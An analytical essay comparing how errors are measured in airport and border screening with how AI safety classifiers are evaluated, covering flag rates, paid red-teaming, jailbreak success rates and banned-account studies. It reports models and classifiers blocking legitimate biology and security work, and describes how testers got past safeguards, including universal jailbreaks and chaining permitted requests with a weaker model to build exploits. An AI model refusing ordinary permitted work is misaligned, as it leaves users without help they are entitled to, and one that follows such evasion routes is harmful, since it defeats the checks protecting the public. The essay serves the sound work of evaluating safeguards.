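This method, called threat image projection, can produce far more data than undercover testers can. If a screener examines 1,000 bags a shift and one in 100 contains a fictional threat, 200 shifts provide 2,000 tests, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about two percentage points. But the method tests only whether someone notices a threat on a screen, not whether a colleague would then find the weapon in the bag. Screeners may also learn to recognize pictures they have seen before.

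Planted images also change the miss rate they are used to measure, because people search less well for things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom found anything stopped searching too soon. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

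A trial in which half of the bags contain weapons can therefore make screeners look much better than they are at work. The volunteers would appear to catch 93% of weapons, when they caught only 70% if weapons were rare. Planted images reduce this problem because they appear during ordinary work. They probably also help screeners catch real weapons, since a screener who sees a fictional gun several times a day has a reason to keep looking. If an airport stopped planting images, its old catch rate might therefore no longer apply.

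### Does behavior detection work?

Program auditors often start by asking whether anyone has shown that a method works at all. TSA's behavior detection officers, who also worked in the agency's PreCheck lanes, watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Roth reported that the program cost about $878 million from fiscal year 2007 through 2012 and had more than 2,800 employees.

GAO's *TSA Behavior Detection Activities* (2013) explains GAO's doubts about these officers. Four reviews of past research, which together covered more than 400 studies, had found that people who judge deception from behavior do about as well as chance, or slightly better. GAO also concluded that problems with the methods of DHS's own 2011 validation study limited its usefulness. Officers also referred passengers for closer screening at different rates. Differences among passengers may have contributed,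 but the variation raised doubts about whether officers were applying the same standard.

DHS disputed GAO's analysis of the signs and didn't agree that the program's funding should be limited until it had better evidence. Weak evidence doesn't prove that the program failed, and some cases support it. Roth describes a customs officer who thought Ahmed Ressam was acting "hinky" in 1999 and had his car searched. The car contained explosives for an attack on Los Angeles International Airport. In 2001, an immigration officer refused entry to a man because he gave evasive answers. The man turned out to be the intended 20th hijacker.

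Like seizures, these successes can't be used to calculate error rates, because nobody knows how many dangerous people other officers let through or how many harmless people seemed just as suspicious. Both cases also happened at the border, and the second depended on questioning someone, which is different from watching a line of passengers.

A fair test would search passengers chosen by behavior officers and passengers chosen at random equally thoroughly, then compare what was found. But terrorists are so rare that neither group would likely contain one. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as drugs or false documents, and people hiding those may behave differently from someone who plans to die in an attack.

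### Why false positives are easier to count

Authorities usually learn about false positives sooner than false negatives. An officer who searches a flagged bag and finds nothing has evidence of a mistake within minutes, and a traveler who wrongly loses trusted status can appeal, but a smuggler who gets through has no reason to report the error.

When violations are rare, there are also far more false positives than false negatives to count. If one traveler in a million carries a bomb and the check misses half the bombs, it produces one false negative for every two million travelers, and screeners may never learn of it.

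Agencies don't always record enough to use this advantage. DHS says CBP can't classify a closer inspection at the border as effective or ineffective, partly because officers do some inspections at random or because a rule requires them. An inspection that finds nothing may therefore be a false positive or a routine check. According to GAO, DHS doesn't plan to change the measure because DHS lacks suitable data on why officers sent people for inspection.

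Counts of false positives can also hide false negatives. In one test that Fishel and colleagues described, an undercover tester with a fake bomb taped to his back set off a metal detector. A screener patted him down and failed to find it. If he had been a real passenger, the miss would have looked like a false alarm in the checkpoint's records.

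## How have errors in AI screening been measured?

AI companies can measure some errors more easily than airports can. They can store an attack and run it against every new classifier, and their software logs each flag. But misses are as hard to count as at the border, because users who get harmful answers don't report them. Most published figures therefore measure either how often a classifier flags ordinary traffic or how well it catches attacks already collected.

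### What a flag rate shows

In its month of shadow deployment, Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any that deserved refusal, although Anthropic describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

Because harmful queries are rare, a classifier's flag rate is close to its false-positive rate whether or not it catches them, so the flag rate doesn't measure how well the classifier works. If 100 of a million queries are harmful, a classifier that catches all of them can have the same flag rate as one that catches none.

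| | Harmful queries caught | False positives | Flag rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 90 | 410 | 0.05% | 90% |
| Poor classifier | 10 | 490 | 0.05% | 10% |

To tell the good classifier from the poor one, someone has to label each flag as right or wrong. They would find that 18% of the good classifier's flags were right, compared with 2% of the poor one's. To learn the catch rate, they would also have to label a sample of the queries that passed.

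The new design may also explain less of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, compared with 87% lower than the original 0.38%. Two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems guarded different models, so the queries may have differed too.

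A company can lower its flag rate by raising the threshold, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the classifier still catches as much harm. The researchers chose thresholds at which the first systems would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

### Paid attackers

Anthropic tested how hard the systems were to break by paying people to try, a practice called red-teaming. Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

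The table adds rough 95% intervals, which treat each query as an independent attempt.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
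| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The second system's rate is less than half the first's, but their intervals overlap almost completely. If the two were equally robust, chance would favor the second by this much about one time in four. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce such a large advantage over the older design less than one time in 20. The newer systems are probably harder to break, but the results don't show which of the three is best.

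The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because testers send many variations of the same idea and one skilled person may find several vulnerabilities. Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, paying more for methods that worked on every question, and giving testers sample questions with the grading criteria. If those changes made the testers more effective, the newer systems are better than their rates indicate.

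The rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries measures how hard it is to find a way past the system. It doesn't measure the share of harmful queries the system catches, because people can reuse a vulnerability once they have found it, and the other queries include many failed attempts, some of them probably clumsy.

The number of hours an attack takes is arguably a better measure for a company that aims to make attacks slow and expensive. Testers found four methods that got the older design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The only such method against the second system took 100 hours. Vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average to find, and the one in the final system took 30. These figures cover only the testers who succeeded. Together, all the testers who attacked the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and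 found one vulnerability.

The result also depends on who does the testing. No bounty hunter found a method that got all eight questions answered against the two-stage cascade. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic similarly reported at the launch of Fable 5 that more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

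### Labeled test sets

The most direct way to estimate a classifier's catch rate is to run it on requests already labeled as harmful. Anthropic did something close to this with its first generation of classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the first stage of the newer system, a probe, as the only classifier, and about 1.4% of about 7,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The attacks came from testers whose work the researchers had not used for training. The first stage may miss fewer attacks in live use, because it escalates about 5.5% of traffic there, while the researchers had set the test threshold to flag only 0.1% of WildChat.

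The success rate understates the probe's miss rate if some of the attempts would have been refused by the model anyway, because those attempts are counted as if the probe had stopped them. If only half would have produced a harmful answer, for example, a success rate of 1.4% means that the probe missed 2.8% of the dangerous ones. The researchers also chose the weights for combining two classifiers on the same attacks they used to test the combination, so it looks somewhat better than it would on new ones.

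The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average false-positive rate can hide this kind of difference. If one user in 100 is a scientist and the system flags 1% of scientists' queries and 0.04% of everyone else's, the average is about 0.05%.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" a labeled set of harmful requests, meaning they catch all or nearly all of them. That is reassuring about familiar kinds of harm, but a test that every good classifier passes can't be used to rank them. The result also covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much the first stage would miss by itself.

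OpenAI has published catch rates for a different layer, the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of that gap may come from how OpenAI chooses its test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models do badly on them. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognize one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

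The jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production. As in a cascade, the share of attacks that get past both layers depends on whether the same attacks tend to get past each one. In the tests, 8.5% of attacks succeeded. If the classifiers caught 90% of those, 0.85% of all attacks would succeed, and if they caught half, 4.25% would.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Anthropic has a similar test, in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model and is told when the safeguards have blocked it. Fable 5.1 did about as well on this test as Fable 5.

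A model's catch rate can also depend on where people use it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without its classifiers, on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model helped with the requested harm in 5.3% of responses through the developer interface, where it had no standing instructions from Anthropic, and in 0.5% of responses in the consumer app, where standing instructions tell it how to handle such requests. Anthropic graded strictly. Some answers discouraged drug use but still counted as harmful because they included too much practical detail.

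### When is an answer a miss?

Outside tests of Fable 5.1 show that it isn't always obvious what to count as an error. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers made a series of requests that were each permitted. In four of those ten sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

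Fable 5.1's safeguards missed nothing in those four sessions if each request is judged separately, but they may have missed all four if requests are judged as part of the whole project. Anthropic argues that the weaker models could probably have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little danger. Testing the weaker models alone on the same tasks would show whether they could.

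Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, its true success rate on harmful topics like these could still be as high as about 3%.

An answer that clearly breaks the rules may still be useless. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ways of getting past the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They therefore graded the detail of the answers as well as counting the attacks that went unflagged.

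Anthropic, with help from its partners, has drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing rates 0. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody else knew about the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge harm, but it means the number of serious jailbreaks can fall because other tools have improved, even if the classifiers haven't.

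### Blocks that users notice

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable to a flag rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If a session contains 20 queries and each has a 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions will have at least one flag. Fable 5's classifiers also covered more subjects, with a much wider safety margin.

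One outside evaluation found a higher rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. These were benchmark tasks, not attempts at misuse, so nearly all of the fallbacks were false positives in the ordinary sense. But the tasks are probably more technical than most people's requests, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

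Biology was especially affected because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions were sent to the weaker model. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to frustrate legitimate users, and acknowledged in August that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

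Complaints are a poor measure of how common false positives are. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on AI development work to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, yet AI researchers objected within hours. Fortune also quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, praising the model without dwelling on its restrictions. How loudly people complain depends on how much a block affects them and whether they have an audience. A student who gets a slightly worse answer about cells may not complain.

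The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gave no rate of missed harm before or after the change.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier catches. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them on harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether the new classifier catches all 20 harmful requests or only ten. Anthropic could show whether the catch rate changed by publishing both classifiers' rates on the same labeled set.

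A similar figure for cybersecurity reflects both better classification and a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities. If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions were for work that is now allowed, the other 70 would have fallen to 40, a drop of about 43%.

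It is also unclear which blocks count as errors. When a classifier blocks a security engineer's harmless request because it falls within Anthropic's safety margin, the block is a false positive, but the classifier has worked as designed. A company can therefore report fewer false positives by narrowing the margin, even if its classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

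### The 99% figure for one technique

Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognize a technique reported by Amazon researchers. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. This is a catch rate for one known technique, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier catches others. Similarly, airport screeners would do well on a repeated test if they had been trained to look where the tester hid a knife the first time.

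Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of trials. Supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300 trials without a miss. Anthropic says any information that gets through in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The technique had exposed little, since every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 had produced.

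Anthropic gave a figure for the new classifier's catch rate but didn't say how much more often it flags harmless coding and debugging. For the biology update, it gave a figure for the reduction in fallbacks but only a general assurance about misses. Outsiders therefore can't work out what Anthropic gave up to get either improvement.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the center's researchers described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". The phrase appears in Anthropic's own announcement, which says that the researchers agreed with it and that it applied to both the old and new safeguards. The old safeguards had failed to stop the Amazon researchers, so the description is little evidence of how much the new classifier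 helped.

### Can banned accounts reveal who is risky?

Companies also try to judge which accounts are risky. OpenAI, for example, trains Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as high-risk. A wrong rating can do more damage than a wrong flag, because it affects every later request the account makes on the subject.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for signs of risk among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

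Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different attack techniques an account used had a similar correlation of 0.27. It also didn't matter whether people used the chat interface, the developer interface or a coding tool. The best marker of a high score was using the model to move between computers inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

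These findings describe the people Anthropic caught, who may differ from the people it missed. For example, if 1,000 people misuse a model, half of them skilled, and the company catches 80% of the unskilled ones and 20% of the skilled, then 400 of the 500 people it catches are unskilled.

| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 400 |
| Unskilled | 400 | 100 |

Skilled attackers would make up one in five banned users but four in five of those still active. A study of the banned accounts would find few skilled attackers because they are better at avoiding bans, which is also why the company should worry about them.

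The way accounts enter the sample can also weaken the measured correlation between skill and risk. Unskilled people who ask for little are less likely to attract an investigation, so the sample leaves out many of the cases in which low skill and low risk go together. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify their techniques, which probably excluded some of the most careful users. Since the score relies partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, activity that the classifiers miss may lower an account's score.

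The study also has no honest users for comparison. About 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, but having Claude Code is a useful warning sign only if a smaller share of honest users have it. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

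Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the behavior that was associated with high scores. This should help it find more people like those it has already caught. But it could reinforce a blind spot, as happens when customs models are trained only on shipments they flagged for inspection.

An outside source could help show which malicious users screening misses. If another company sent Anthropic a list of 50 malicious users it had found independently, and Anthropic had already banned 30 of them, that would suggest a catch rate of about 60%. The estimate would be too high if both companies tended to notice the same careless people.

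### Covert tests and random samples

Published tests of AI safeguards come close to the covert tests and random examinations used at borders without quite matching either.

Red-teaming resembles a covert test, but the company usually knows who the testers are. In its later campaigns, Anthropic gave bounty hunters a special model name to connect to, partly so they could query it for free. This tests the classifiers well, but not whether the company would notice the same activity from an ordinary paying account, link it to other accounts or ban the user.

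The Fable 5.1 system card contains the nearest equivalent to a random examination. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Because the sessions come from real work and are labeled, this gives a much better estimate of false positives than a count of fallbacks. Its main weaknesses are that people may ask an older model for different things and that the language model can mislabel sessions.

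Anthropic drew a second sample, of requests to find vulnerabilities, from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. Such a sample can show how often the safeguards block requests that the probes flag, but it excludes requests that the probes miss.

To estimate how many harmful requests its classifiers miss, a company would have to label a random sample of the requests they passed. In the earlier cascade example, the two stages together caught 85.5% of harmful requests. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, about 14.5 of every million requests would be harmful and get through. Finding ten of them would take a sample of roughly 690,000. A language model could read the sample first. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless requests, people would have about 700 to check, which is manageable. But the estimate would be too low if the language model missed the same kinds of harmful requests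 as the classifiers.

Covert tests need far fewer requests because the testers know that every one is harmful. CBP ran only 213 covert tests at land crossings in six years, but a company could send 3,000 test requests in a week through ordinary accounts. Catching all of them would show that its miss rate is below 0.1%. The company would have to keep any harmful answers secure and replace the requests often, since its classifiers might otherwise learn to recognize the tests.

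Such tests would also reveal safeguards that aren't running. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary software bugs could let harmful requests through as effectively as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had an 11-month gap, which one test request a day from a contractor's account would probably have exposed within a day or two.
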